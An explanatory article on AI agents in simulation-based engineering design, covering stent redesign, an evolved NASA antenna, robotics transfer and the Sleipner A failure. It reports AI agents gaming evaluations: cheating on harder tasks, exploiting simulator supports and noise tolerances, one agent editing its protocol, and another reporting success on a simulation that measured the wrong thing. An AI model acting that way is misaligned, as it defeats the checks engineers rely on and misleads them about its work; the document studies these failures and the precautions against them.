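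All 13 models took shortcuts more often on harder tasks, including the two Claude models, whose rates reached 1.8% and 1.2%. A typical honest solution to these tasks took 23 tool calls instead of 12, while the available shortcuts stayed the same. This is relevant to engineering, where an honest improvement may take many simulations. Protecting the grading files, checking each step and tightening the output format cut the average rate of shortcut use from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no loss of successful work.

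Newer models have replaced the ones Thaman tested. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a reward-hacking test that measures how often each of 20 models cheated across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further results from the tracker, including 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The uncertainty range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between models mean little.

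Instructions and setting also affect whether agents cheat. In Vaid's experiments, when agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. An engineer who tells an agent only to raise a score creates a similar situation.

The tests behind these figures don't measure the rate of simulator exploits, but mostly count actions that a reviewer can recognise as improper, such as altering a scorer or deleting another team's file. The model in the solar study could have earned its false scores without any such action, because its task was to write geometry and the simulator miscalculated the result. A model with a low cheating rate may therefore produce as many simulator exploits as one with a high rate.

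Even a low rate of exploiting faults matters in a long search, as with a rare simulator bug. If each of a model's proposals independently had a 0.8% chance of exploiting a fault, a search of 200 proposals would have an 80% chance of including at least one that did.

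## A stent redesigned by an AI agent

The solar team patched its evaluator after each exploit appeared. Alexandra Starostina and colleagues at the Helmholtz-Zentrum Hereon, a German research centre, and three partner institutions tried to close the loopholes before their main search began. Their paper, *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, describes how they gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the computer-aided design (CAD) model of a magnesium stent and a budget of 15 simulations. The agent lowered the main measure of strain by 32%, and the language model calls cost US$19.

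### The stent and its simulation

A stent is a small tubular scaffold that holds a narrowed blood vessel open. This one has five rings of zigzag struts, with eight links between neighbouring rings. Each ring has twelve bends, called crowns. A doctor moves the stent into place crimped onto a balloon, then inflates the balloon to bend the crowns open. When the balloon deflates, the stent springs back a little, which engineers call recoil. The stent starts as a tube 16 mm across and expands to about 23 mm. Typical coronary stents are 2.5 to 4 mm across, according to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in *Non-Clinical Engineering Tests and Recommended Labeling for Intravascular Stents* (2010).

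Magnesium dissolves in the body over time, but its alloys tolerate much less stretching than the metals in permanent stents. The strain in the crowns therefore largely decides whether expansion damages the stent. If a strut of width w bends by an extra angle φ (in radians), spread evenly over a length s, the strain at its edge is roughly

wφ / (2s).

A strut 0.8 mm wide that bends by 0.4 radians over 1 mm has a strain of 0.16. If the same bend spreads over 1.5 mm, the strain falls to 0.107. The original design concentrated most of the bending at the tip of each crown, because the struts narrowed there from 0.963 mm to 0.785 mm. Resistance to permanent bending grows with the square of the width, so the tip was about a third weaker than the rest of the strut.

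A full simulation of crimping and expansion takes 17 hours or more, so the researchers optimised on a reduced model that takes about two hours. It leaves out crimping, damage and the blood vessel. A rigid cylinder replaces the balloon, expands the uncrimped stent and withdraws.

### The objective and the limits

A program scores each design by averaging the strain in the five most strained elements of each crown, then taking the 90th percentile of the 60 averages. The researchers call this score Q. They did not use the single highest strain because it depends strongly on the mesh and on the points that hold the simulated stent in place.

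Q is a percentile, so five crowns could reach any strain without changing it. The researchers therefore also report the highest strain in any crown. In the winning design this was 0.113, only slightly above the Q of 0.108, so the low score did not come from shifting strain into crowns that don't affect Q.

| | Original | Limit | Winning design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.1604 | none | 0.1085 |
| Inner diameter after recoil (mm) | 21.259 | at least 21.249 | 21.252 |
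| Shortening (mm) | 1.331 | at most 1.361 | 1.202 |
| Metal volume (mm³) | 229.19 | at most 229.19 | 228.55 |
| Length before expansion (mm) | 38.74 | at most 41 | 39.13 |

*Figures from Starostina and colleagues.*

### Four loopholes closed in advance

The researchers set the objective, the limits and their tolerances before the first call to the language model. If they later preferred a looser tolerance, they had to report both and label the looser one. The FDA likewise recommends that manufacturers set protocols and acceptance criteria before testing a stent.

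The shortening limit has three versions: the original stent's own 1.331 mm, the 1.361 mm stated to the agent, and 1.531 mm for comparing methods, which allows for differences between meshes. The best design in the agent's first round had a Q 24% below the original's but shortened by 1.440 mm. It passes only the loosest version, so no design in that round is valid under the limit stated to the agent. The winning design passes all three.

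A second rule covers designs that the program can't build, mesh or simulate. Each one counts as invalid, uses up one simulation and gets a Q of 0.25, far worse than the original. Without this rule, a search could try risky shapes without penalty. A crash might even produce a false good score, as when an overflow caused Feldt's brake simulator to record no stress.

The third rule states every limit as an absolute value, because a design can meet a percentage limit by changing the quantity the percentage is based on. The original stent is 38.74 mm long and shortens by 1.331 mm, or 3.43%. If a designer lengthens it to the permitted 41 mm and it still shortens by 1.331 mm, the percentage falls to 3.25%, which wrongly suggests an improvement. A limit of 3.43% would let the longer stent shorten by 1.41 mm, more than the original does.

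In early trials, GPT-6 Astra answered three prompts that described the part as a stent, and two of the answers lengthened it. The researchers give this as their reason for using an absolute limit on shortening. FDA recommends reporting shortening as a percentage of the length on the catheter, which helps doctors choose the right size of stent. But a percentage is a poor limit when a search can change the length, because the same amount of shortening is a smaller percentage of a longer stent. The absolute limits have a smaller gap, because they set no minimum length and would accept a shorter stent that covers less of the vessel. The winning design is slightly longer than the original, so it did not use this gap.

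The last rule is that two designs count as different only if their scores differ by more than 0.004. Every design gets a new mesh, so two nearly identical stents can score differently. To estimate this noise, the researchers rebuilt four designs with struts a thousandth of a millimetre thinner, which should have changed almost nothing. All four scores rose, by 0.0008 to 0.0031. From these changes the researchers estimated the typical difference between two rebuilds at about 0.002, and they set the threshold at twice that. Four rebuilds give only a rough estimate, but the agent's improvement was 0.052, about 13 times the threshold.

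All four scores probably rose because the researchers had chosen the best designs from earlier searches, and such designs tend to score well partly because of lucky meshes. The winning design showed a small effect of this kind when rebuilt, with its score rising from 0.1085 to 0.1088.

Other projects need different precautions. In their CAD tasks, Cole and colleagues set the baseline at the score of a copied public model, so programs that returned a stored model gained very little.

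### How the agent changed the stent

The agent wrote files that set dimensions in the CAD model, and a separate program built, meshed, simulated and scored each design. The agent could read the strain in every element and analyse it with its own code. It submitted up to three designs at a time, with reasons and predictions for each.

The CAD model has about 1,650 adjustable values. Each of the 60 crowns has three general settings and up to six small bumps, and each bump takes four values, which makes 60 × (3 + 6 × 4) = 1,620. The links and shared settings account for the rest. The total overstates how many independent choices the agent made, because in most designs it gave whole families of crowns the same shape. Each of those designs can be described with only 27 to 40 values.

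In its first round, the agent tested three ideas. Longer legs (the straight parts between crowns) lowered Q by 15% but left the stent too narrow after recoil. Less narrowing at the crown tips, combined with shorter legs, made Q worse. Moving metal towards the tips of most crowns, along with changes to the links, lowered Q by 24%. The agent then refined the third idea and lengthened the legs by about a fifth. In its last two rounds it corrected individual crowns, but this changed Q by less than the noise threshold.

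The budget of 15 simulations excludes earlier pilot sessions, in which the agent simulated at least 16 other designs and asked for changes that the CAD model couldn't yet make. The researchers added these options to the model, including the bumps on the crown edges. In the main run, the agent received the finished CAD model but none of the pilot designs or results.

### The shuffled-results control

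An agent that receives simulation results may ignore them and rely on what it already knows about stents. To test this, the researchers replayed the main run up to a chosen round and let the agent continue twice with the real results and twice with shuffled ones. They shuffled the results by swapping strains among crowns of the same kind, so the numbers looked plausible but were assigned to the wrong crowns.

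After the first round, the agent predicted which three crowns would have the highest strains in each of six new designs. When it was given real results, 12 of the 18 crowns it named were among the five most strained in their designs. When it was given shuffled results, only one was, but 14 were among the five most strained according to the shuffled data. Random guessing would get about 1.5 of the 18 right by either measure. This is good evidence that the agent's predictions depended on the data.

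The evidence about the agent's design changes is weaker. The researchers repeated the test from just before the winning design, where the agent had corrected single crowns. With real data, the agent aimed changes at the most strained crowns in both continuations. With shuffled data, it did so in neither, but it also didn't move its main reinforcement to the crowns falsely marked as strained. It changed shared settings instead, and the test doesn't show why. The researchers built these designs but didn't simulate them, so the test can't show how much of the 32% came from reading the results.

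The errors in the agent's predictions of Q fell from between 0.010 and 0.020 in the first round to at most 0.0035 from the fourth round on, but all 11 predictions after the first round were too optimistic. An engineer could expect this from any designer who submits the options with the best predicted scores.

The stent results come from only two runs, the pilot sessions and the main run, both with the same model. Results on two smaller problems varied widely between runs. Mistral Large 4, another language model, lowered the peak stress around a hole in a plate by 27% in its worst run and 39% in its best. A second main run on the stent could end well above or below 32%. The original stent also had obvious room for improvement, since a single call to GPT-6 Astra, with no tools, lowered Q by 7.5% by giving the struts a uniform width. The original stent derives from an openly published research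 design, and Starostina and colleagues leave open whether an agent could improve a state-of-the-art commercial stent.

### Exploits that still appeared

In the simulation, the researchers hold three points on the middle ring to stop the stent from sliding or turning. These supports don't exist in a real vessel, and they artificially load the six nearest crowns. In one pilot test, the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra the usual numbers but replaced the physical descriptions with neutral terms such as "p1" and "fixed points". The model proposed moving a link away from a crown next to a support, which would have avoided a flaw in the simulation without improving the stent.

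Even in the simulator, the move did not improve Q, and it increased shortening by 66%. Choosing Q as the score probably helped. When the researchers moved the supports to another ring, the most strained crown improved by 10% but Q improved by only 1.4%, so a score based on that crown would have rewarded such a move much more. The test was a single call, so it is weak evidence that describing the physics prevents these proposals.

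The tolerances also let the search go slightly past its limits. The winning stent is 0.007 mm narrower than the original after recoil, which uses most of the 0.01 mm that the researchers had allowed for noise. The effect is clearer in a smaller problem, a single crown with four adjustable values. Its simulation gives the same result every time, so there is no noise to allow for, but the limits still had a tolerance of 0.001 mm.

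| Best run of each method | Strain reduction with the tolerance | Strain reduction with exact limits |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 22.3% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.7% | 2.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.3% | 14.8% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 19.3% | 19.3% |
| Bayesian optimisation | 15.4% | 5.1% |

*Each row shows one run under both readings. Bayesian optimisation uses a statistical model to choose each new design.*

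Mistral's run found no design that both met the exact limits and improved on the original. The tolerance may not account for the whole 22.3%, since a slight adjustment might have brought the design inside the limit while keeping most of the gain. But the run does show that a search will use a tolerance meant for error to find designs that score better.

In another session on this problem, an agent running the older model Qwen 3.5 edited the protocol after a second agent, acting as a critic, wrongly objected to the formula for metal volume. The researchers left the session out of the comparison and told later agents not to edit the protocol, though an instruction protects it less well than a file the agents can't change.

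Agents can also get around a simulation budget by writing their own simulator. This was easy for the plate with a hole, so the researchers forbade it and scanned the agents' programs for violations. The scan flagged 13 of 746 programs. The researchers read those 13 and found that none simulated the plate.

### Tosca and the strain outside its target

The researchers also ran Tosca, an industrial shape optimiser, on the stent with 15 simulations. Tosca moves points on the mesh surface after each simulation. The researchers set it to lower the peak von Mises stress, a combined measure that engineers use to predict when metal will yield. This objective counted stress only on the surfaces that Tosca could move. The links, the supports and a 0.5 mm margin around them stayed fixed.

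Tosca lowered its own target by 39%. Q had fallen 10% by the third simulation, but then rose and stayed between 0.146 and 0.155. Strain had built up in the fixed patches, where strain was excluded from the target, and the highest strain in any element reached 0.47.

Including those patches would probably not have been enough, because the model holds stress constant beyond the last point in its material data, at a strain of 0.177 and a stress of 247.5 megapascals. An element strained to 0.47 therefore shows the same stress as one strained to 0.18. The objective was underspecified, and this simplification in the simulator made the problem worse.

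The researchers followed Tosca's standard examples and did not tune its settings after seeing the results. They say an expert might succeed with a different set-up, so these runs don't show that Tosca is unsuitable for stents. Tosca also ran without the limits on inner diameter and shortening, which put it at a disadvantage. When it started from the uniform struts that GPT-6 Astra had proposed in a single call, it lowered Q by a further 14%, or 12% when the researchers measured both designs on fresh meshes. Together, GPT-6 Astra's proposal and Tosca's changes brought Q 20% below the original.

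A coarse mesh exaggerated how much Tosca reduced the stress in the plate with a hole, an example bundled with Tosca. On this mesh, which has only 16 elements along a quarter of the hole, the peak stress fell from 162.3 to 95.5 megapascals, a drop of 41%. On a mesh six times as fine, the same two shapes had peaks of 171.6 and 109.4 megapascals, a drop of 36%. Tosca had produced a sharp step in the edge of the hole that the coarse mesh couldn't resolve. The coarse mesh also understated the stress in designs that agents made with it, by 4% to 10%. The CAD model let the agents add only smooth bumps, which probably limited the error.

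### When models write the simulation

People wrote and checked the simulation set-up for the stent. In a separate test, six language models had to write the simulation, the objective and the limits themselves. The task was to choose the widths of a bar so that it strained as little as possible when pulled. The best answer, a uniform bar, was already known.

Five of the models produced a working study in 10 of 11 sessions and found the right answer in nine. Qwen 3.5 succeeded in one of nine sessions. In five others, its first design never ran, partly because of a fault in how error messages reached the model. In the remaining three, it accepted a simulation that ran but measured the wrong thing, and reported success. One simulation used an elastic material, which can't deform permanently, one had a pulling force of zero, and one recorded no strain, which gives every bar a perfect score.

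Errors like these are common in harder tasks. In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write 220 simulations for MOOSE, an open-source finite element program. After the models had used error messages to repair their files, 39% to 40% of the cases ran but represented the wrong physics. For example, a heat simulation may lack a heat source and still produce a smooth, believable temperature field.

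Song and colleagues then used a program to work out which equations each file contained and compare them with the intended ones. When the models received a list of the differences, the share of wrong but running simulations fell to between 28% and 31%. A language model derived the intended equations from the request, so the program could not catch an error if that model misread the request. The percentages also depend on the study's definitions, which counted a case as wrong if it scored below 0.85 on a weighted checklist and as running if the solver started without an early error.

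*Reliability by Architecture* (2026) describes the same problem and argues for explicitly dividing the work between language models and ordinary, predictable code. Asking the model to explain its result may not help. According to *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026), an agent can defend a wrong simulation with sophisticated, consistent arguments, and further questions only lengthen the defence.

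Tests written by the same agent have a similar weakness. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) examined 249 runs in which an agent submitted faulty finite element code after checking it. In 28.5% of them, the tests contained the same error as the code. More often, in 73.1%, the tests covered too little.

Hamdi and colleagues then assigned coding and testing to separate agents. In this experiment, which they describe as exploratory, the estimated chance that three attempts at a task would all succeed was 88.8%, compared with at most 78.8% for any model working as a single agent. Their other results also support dividing the work, because the model that wrote the most correct code produced tests that met the standard 49.9% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the best tester.

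### The check in a fuller model

The researchers checked one of the agent's stents using Dirk Steglich and Jacques Besson's more detailed model of the same stent. The model simulates crimping, release, expansion and a second release. It also accounts for magnesium behaving differently when stretched and squeezed, and for tiny voids growing in the metal. Crimping and expansion bend the crowns in opposite directions, so a model that leaves out crimping can miss damage. The FDA recommends including a stent's whole stress history, from manufacture through crimping to use.

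The agent never saw this model, so it could not exploit its errors. The checked design came from the pilot sessions, and its Q in the reduced model was 25% lower than the original's.

| Result in the fuller model | Original | Agent's pilot design |
|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile of crown strains | 100 | 86 |
| Most strained crown | 100 | 76 |
| Stent diameter when the worst spot passes the damage threshold | 15.2 mm | 16.1 mm |
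| Voids at the worst spot, fully expanded | 3.4% | 1.2% |
| Share of metal past the damage threshold | 7.0% | 8.6% |
| Crimping force | 100 | about 116 |

*Strains and force relative to the original.*

The improvement in the main strain measure shrank from 25% to 14%. Crimping may explain part of the difference, but the two models also used different magnesium alloys, so the comparison can't separate the causes.

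The agent's design had 63% less damage than the original at the worst spot, a real improvement in the place most likely to break. But both stents still begin to fail before they are fully open. In this model, voids begin to join up when they fill 0.3% of the metal, and at full expansion they filled four times that much in the agent's design and about 11 times in the original. The researchers had chosen an alloy that accumulates damage quickly, so a tougher alloy might perform better.

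More of the metal exceeded the threshold in the agent's design because Q rewards lower peak strain and doesn't measure how much metal carries high strain. Spreading the bending lowers the peaks but strains more of the stent. Whether this is a good trade-off depends on how the stent would fail. A single crack may start at the point of highest strain, while widespread damage could weaken many crowns at once or affect how the magnesium dissolves.

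The reduced model could not have predicted the crimping problems. The agent's design needed about 16% more force to crimp, and the tips of facing crowns touched when it was fully crimped. To prevent this, an engineer would have to add a crimping step or a minimum gap to the task.

Nobody reports running the winning 32% design through the fuller model, although the check would probably take only a day or two of computing. The pilot result is a poor substitute because the two stents differ in ways that affect crimping. The winning design has wider struts than the pilot design (0.97 mm compared with 0.78 mm) and longer legs between the crowns. Its published dimensions imply a gap of about 2.1 mm between facing crown tips before crimping, compared with 2.5 mm in the original, so its tips might touch too.

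The check was also less independent than one by an outside laboratory. Steglich works at the same research centre, supplied the original stent and ran the simulations. Both models use finite elements, and neither result comes from measuring one of the agent's stents.

The study does not report making a stent from any of the agent's designs. The physical data behind the reduced model come from *SMART-RIm*, in which Steglich, Bohlen and Wiese pulled and compressed samples from extruded magnesium rods 6 mm in diameter. Such tests measure the alloy but can't reveal flaws that a laser leaves when it cuts thin struts. In its final summary, the agent wrote that its results were "not a fracture, fatigue, or clinical validation".

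FDA recommends several tests that would fill this gap. A laboratory could squeeze an expanded stent and compare the force with the simulated value, which would also show whether the longer legs had weakened it. The study's limits don't check for this weakening, because they apply to the inner diameter with no vessel pressing on the stent. For long-term use, FDA asks for durability tests equivalent to ten years of heartbeats, and for additional tests if the stent dissolves. It also recommends examining expanded stents under a microscope for cracks, which would directly test the fuller model's prediction that damage begins on the inner edge of a crown.

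## An evolved spacecraft antenna tested in hardware

NASA built and measured an antenna whose shape an evolutionary algorithm had produced, then launched it in March 2006 on Space Technology 5 (ST5), a mission of three satellites, each about half a metre across. Its designers, Linden, Hornby and colleagues, call it the first computer-evolved antenna deployed for any application and the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

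### Bent wire as a program

NASA planned to put the Space Technology 5 satellites about 35,000 kilometres above the Earth, where they would exchange signals with a 34-metre dish on the ground. Each antenna had to weigh less than 165 grams, fit into a cylinder about 15 centimetres high and wide, transmit at 8.47 gigahertz and receive at 7.21 gigahertz (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003, *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*).

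Two further requirements covered gain and the voltage standing wave ratio (VSWR). Gain, measured in dBic, compares the power an antenna sends in one direction with that of an ideal antenna that radiates circularly polarised waves equally in all directions. At 0 dBic the two are equal, and at −5 dBic the antenna sends about a third as much power as the ideal one. VSWR measures how much power the antenna reflects into its feed line. At a ratio of 1 the antenna reflects none of the power, at 1.2 it reflects 0.8% and at 1.5 it reflects 4%.

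The team fixed the general form as a short feed wire with four identical arms, each turned 90° from its neighbour. The algorithm designed one arm, and the software copied it three times. The arm was stored as a small program of drawing commands. The command forward(length, radius) adds a straight piece of wire at the current position, and three rotate commands change the direction of the next piece. If two commands follow the same piece of wire, the arm branches. Every piece starts where another ends, so the search could not produce the floating parts that appeared in the solar panel study.

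A separate algorithm evolved arms without branches and stored the coordinates of each bend. An arm with four segments took 12 numbers.

Both algorithms used the Numerical Electromagnetics Code, a simulator of the fields around wires. Each satellite was 13 to 15 wavelengths across, which made it slow to simulate, so the team replaced it with an infinite metal plane during the search. They then reanalysed the designs on a plate with the size and shape of the satellite's top.

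### How the score allowed for error

The branching algorithm minimised

F = V × G × O, with
G = 1 + 0.1 Σ max(0, 0.5 − g) and O = 1 + 0.1n.

Here g is the gain in one direction, and the sum covers directions 5° apart, all the way around the antenna and from 40° to 90° from its axis. The term n is the number of directions with a gain below 0.01 dBic, and V is the product of the VSWR values at the two frequencies. Any rise in VSWR above 1.15 for transmitting or 1.25 for receiving counts three times as much.

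A gain of −0.5 dBic in just one of the grid's roughly 800 directions raises both G and O from 1 to 1.1, which worsens the score by 21%. If the team had scored average gain instead, that weak spot would have changed the result by about a thousandth of a decibel, and the search could have produced an antenna whose strong signals in some directions offset blind spots in others.

The required gain was 0 dBic, but Lohn and colleagues set the target at 0.5 dBic to leave room for errors in the simulator. Gain above 0.5 dBic or a VSWR below 1.1 did not improve the score. Without such a cap, a search can exploit an error that makes a design look impossibly good, as the car optimisers did with drag. The cap does not protect against an error that makes a failing antenna look adequate.

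To allow for imprecise manufacture, the program scored each design several times with small random changes to the joint angles and wire radii, and kept the worst score. A design that scores well only because of an exact gap between two wires loses its advantage when the gap changes. Antennas evolved with these random changes also tended to work over a wider range of frequencies, probably because small changes in shape shift the frequency an antenna is tuned to. The robust method in topology optimisation follows the same principle of scoring a design by its worst result under small variations.

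The random changes could not reveal an error common to every evaluation, such as modeling the metal plane as infinite. The team depended on the second analysis and on measurement to find such errors.

The algorithm without branches used a less complete score, which rewarded gain alone and left out VSWR. Gain, as engineers define it, excludes power reflected at the feed, so a search could have found an antenna with an excellent pattern that sent much of its power back down the line. The omission apparently did no harm. In a 2004 award entry, Lohn, Hornby and Linden report that the best antennas from the two algorithms performed very similarly when built.

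### A lower orbit

While the four-arm antenna was in flight-qualification tests, NASA changed the launch vehicle, which put the satellites into a much lower orbit (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2005, *Evolutionary design of a single-wire circularly-polarized X-band antenna*). The Earth fills more of the view from a lower orbit, and the specification now also required a gain of at least −5 dBic within 40° of the antenna's axis.

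No arm shape could have met this requirement, because radiation from the sideways currents in four identical arms cancels along the axis, and currents parallel to the axis do not radiate in that direction. The old score began at 40°, so it did not penalize the missing signal along the axis. The antenna had met the requirements it was designed for, and a longer search with the same encoding would have produced only antennas with the same symmetry.

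The team switched to a single arm. They also ruled out branches, which they had found difficult to build precisely. Because the satellites spin about 40 times a minute, an uneven pattern would make the signal rise and fall, so the new score replaced the count of weak directions with a penalty for variation in gain around the axis. For directions up to 80° from the axis, the penalty for low gain became

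0 if g ≥ 2,
2 − g if 0 ≤ g < 2, and
2 − 3g if g < 0.

A gain of 1 dBic thus incurs a penalty of 1 point, and a gain of −1 dBic incurs a penalty of 5. The program weighted these penalties by direction. At the transmitting frequency, the weight rose from 0.4 near the axis, where the requirement was loose, to 4 at 70°.

| | Requirement | Target, four-arm antenna | Target, single-arm antenna |
|---|---|---|---|
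| Gain, 0° to 35° from axis | at least −5 dBic (added later) | none | 2 dBic, low weight |
| Gain, 40° to 80° | at least 0 dBic | 0.5 dBic | 2 dBic |
| Gain, 85° to 90° | none | 0.5 dBic | −3 dBic |
| VSWR, transmitting | below 1.2 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| VSWR, receiving | below 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

*The VSWR targets are the values above which the penalty becomes steeper. Figures from Lohn and colleagues and Linden and colleagues.*

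Within a month of the change, the team had evolved the new antenna and built a prototype. Computing was a small part of the work, since the original search had taken about 10 hours, according to SpaceNews.

### From the test chamber to orbit

The team measured its prototypes at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb radio waves. Lohn and colleagues describe the four-arm antenna as fully compliant, but its measured VSWR was slightly above the limits. They attributed this to a mismatch in the test equipment and predicted that correcting it would bring the values within the limits. They may well be right, but their claim of compliance with this requirement rested on that prediction. Linden and colleagues report that chamber tests confirmed the single-arm antenna met the revised requirements. That antenna went into space on 22 March 2006.

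A pass shows only that the simulator's errors were too small to push the antenna over a limit. Comparing simulated with measured values would be a better test of the simulator's accuracy. Linden and colleagues make that comparison for a later antenna, designed for the TDRS-C relay satellite, and write that laboratory results "correspond well with simulation".

NASA had also hired the Physical Science Laboratory at New Mexico State University, which designed an antenna of four helical wires by conventional methods. Each satellite carries one antenna on top and one underneath, so the NASA team measured pairs on a mock-up. Two helical antennas reached an efficiency of 38%, a helical antenna paired with an evolved one reached 80%, and two evolved antennas reached 93%. The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, compared with five for the helical antenna, and did not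 need the helical antenna's phasing circuit.

Lohn and colleagues state in their award entry that their antenna met the mission requirements and the contractor's did not. According to their 2003 paper, the mission's managers had also issued a "desired" pattern, with gain rising to 4 dBic at 90° from the axis, and were willing to accept an antenna that came closer to it. The contractor designed for that pattern, while the evolutionary search aimed only at the formal limits. Judging both antennas by the formal limits therefore favours the evolved one. The efficiency measurements are better evidence of its quality.

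### Why antennas are a favourable case

A field simulator includes nearly everything that determines an antenna's pattern, because the equations that govern radio waves are known exactly and a metal wire has few uncertain properties. It doesn't have to predict turbulence, friction or crack growth. Thompson's evolved circuit, by contrast, relied on effects that ordinary circuit simulators leave out. Field simulators are still approximate and can become unreliable when wires nearly touch.

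The antenna is also easy to test, because a prototype is just a few pieces of wire and engineers can measure its gain and VSWR directly in a test chamber, in the same units as the specification. A stent maker has no comparable way to measure ten years of wear in an artery.

Linden and colleagues argue that evolutionary design can contribute wherever simulators are fast, accurate and capable enough, and they expect their success to carry over to other fields. Two antenna projects are weak evidence that it will, and many fields can't simulate designs accurately enough.

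### Methods for less certain physics

Robots slip, bump into things and wear out their motors, so robotics researchers have needed other ways to narrow the simulation-to-reality gap. In the 1990s, Nick Jakobi and colleagues evolved robot controllers in simulators with added sensor and motor noise. The controllers transferred best when the simulated noise resembled the real robot's. Controllers evolved without noise came to depend on unrealistically precise signals, while too much noise could lead them to depend on the noise itself. Jakobi later proposed randomly varying every feature that a simulator represents poorly, so that no controller could succeed by relying on those features.

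Domain randomisation applies this idea to physical parameters. During training, the simulator draws values such as friction and mass from chosen ranges, and the robot has to cope with all of them. A range may be too narrow to include the real value, or so wide that it includes conditions in which the task is impossible.

In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) had a language model choose the ranges, guided by what they call a physics prior. They computed this prior in four steps.

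1. They trained an initial controller in the standard simulator.
2. They changed one parameter, such as friction, and left the others at their usual values.
3. They ran the controller and recorded whether it still succeeded.
4. They repeated this over many values and took the lowest and highest successful ones as the parameter's bounds.

The language model then chose which parameters to vary and their ranges within those bounds. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI agents that write programs for machines, notes that without the prior, 15 of 16 settings produced jerky or unsafe behaviour on the real robot.

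Because the prior changes one parameter at a time, it can accept slippery ground and a heavy load separately even though the controller would fail when they occur together. It also measures what a simulated controller can tolerate, so it does not show that the real robot's values lie within the bounds.

Correcting the objective mattered at least as much in this experiment. A simulated robot can often score higher by overexerting its motors, so Ma and colleagues told the language model to include safety terms when it wrote the scoring function. The review gives these speeds for a real four-legged robot:

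| Training | Forward speed (m/s) |
|---|---|
| No safety instruction, fixed physics | 0.0 |
| Safety instruction, fixed physics | 1.21 |
| Safety instruction, varied physics (best controller) | 1.83 |
| Score and ranges designed by people | 1.32 |

The 1.83 is somewhat inflated because Ma and colleagues picked the best controller by its result on the robot. They could not rank the controllers fairly in simulation, since each had trained under different conditions.

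Varying the physics doesn't fix a score that rewards the wrong behaviour. Li and colleagues cite BIRD, a comparison of methods that use language models to write scoring functions. In simulated walking and crawling, 9 of 67 controllers exceeded 75% of a reference score, and two human raters judged all nine unnatural.

Another approach makes transfer part of the objective. Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux tested a few controllers on a real robot and measured how far each one's behaviour departed from the simulation. They used these results to estimate the discrepancy for untested controllers, then searched for designs with high simulated performance and a small estimated discrepancy. This steers the search away from exploits without anyone having to identify the fault in the simulator. It can also discard a good design that the simulator represents badly.

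Calibration uses measurements to correct the simulator. In SimEX, a system covered by the review, a coding agent adjusts its simulator after a few physical trials, then uses it to diagnose failures and screen repairs. The system learned tasks such as folding a towel with about ten minutes of robot time. However, several explanations may still fit the results of a few trials. If a robot moves too fast in simulation, the simulated motor may be too strong or the friction too low, and one speed measurement isn't enough to tell which.

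Li and colleagues write that researchers rarely measure whether success in simulation transfers to the robot. ReSkill, a system tested in both settings, rebuilds a task in simulation from a single human demonstration, develops a program there and runs it unchanged on the robot. Over eight tasks with ten trials each, its programs succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials (90%) and 62 of 80 real ones (78%). With so few trials, the true drop could be from about 1 to 24 percentage points.

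Transfer can also fail completely. In a robotic endoscopy project, replaying recorded data suggested that a combination of controllers would work, but all 16 physical insertion attempts ended in an emergency stop. Given physical results that people had labelled, a coding agent then raised the number of successful insertions from 2 to 17 out of 21 over four versions.

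## The Sleipner A platform and independent checking of calculations

The concrete base of Sleipner A, a North Sea gas platform, sank off Norway on 23 August 1991. Engineers had designed the platform without AI, choosing the shape and setting up the computer analysis themselves. The analysis gave about half the true force at a critical point, the engineers sized the reinforcement to that figure, and several rounds of checking missed the mistake. An automated design process that relies on a faulty simulation can fail in the same way.

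### Where three cells meet

The base that Norwegian Contractors was building for Statoil, the state oil company, was a cluster of 24 hollow concrete cells, four of which extended upwards as shafts to carry the deck. As Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000) explain in *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, the walls between cells were straight, and where three cells met they enclosed a small triangular space called a tricell. The 32 tricells were open at the top, so they filled with seawater once the cells were submerged. The water pressed outwards on the tricell walls, with no water pressure to oppose it where the cell on the other side was dry.

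Water pressure on the base was highest during construction, when the base had to sit about 20 metres deeper than it would in service. To fit the deck, the builders had to sink the base until its top was nearly under water, float the deck over it and raise the base again. Thicker walls would have been stronger, but a base that is too heavy won't float, so designers of these platforms accept low safety factors. Sleipner A's designers specified outer walls 490 millimetres thick instead of 500, which suggests they believed their calculations were precise.

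### A mesh that halved the force

Shear force tends to slide one part of a wall past the next. A tricell wall under water pressure behaves like a beam held at both ends, and each end carries half the load. For a wall of length L under pressure p, the shear force at each end, per metre of height, is

V = pL / 2.

The simulation association NAFEMS uses a wall 5 metres long in its simplified model of the tricell. Under 65 metres of seawater, the pressure is about 0.65 megapascals and V is about 1.6 meganewtons, roughly the weight of 170 tonnes. This result follows from symmetry and the balance of forces, so it doesn't depend on how stiff the concrete is.

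The design team took the shear force from a finite element model that divided the base into 23,000 elements. Statoil's investigators found that the computed shear forces where the wall failed were 53% of the correct values, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991). SINTEF, the research institute that advised them, reports this as a 47% underestimate.

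In *Resonating Cultures*, Wackers (2004) used internal reports and interviews to trace how the mesh came about. The team had thinned the walls to save concrete and weight, then found that the tricell walls were too long for their thickness. Filling the sharp corners of each tricell with concrete shortened the walls but also reduced the number of elements along each wall from six to four. Some of these elements were skewed, with angles 13° or 26° off a right angle.

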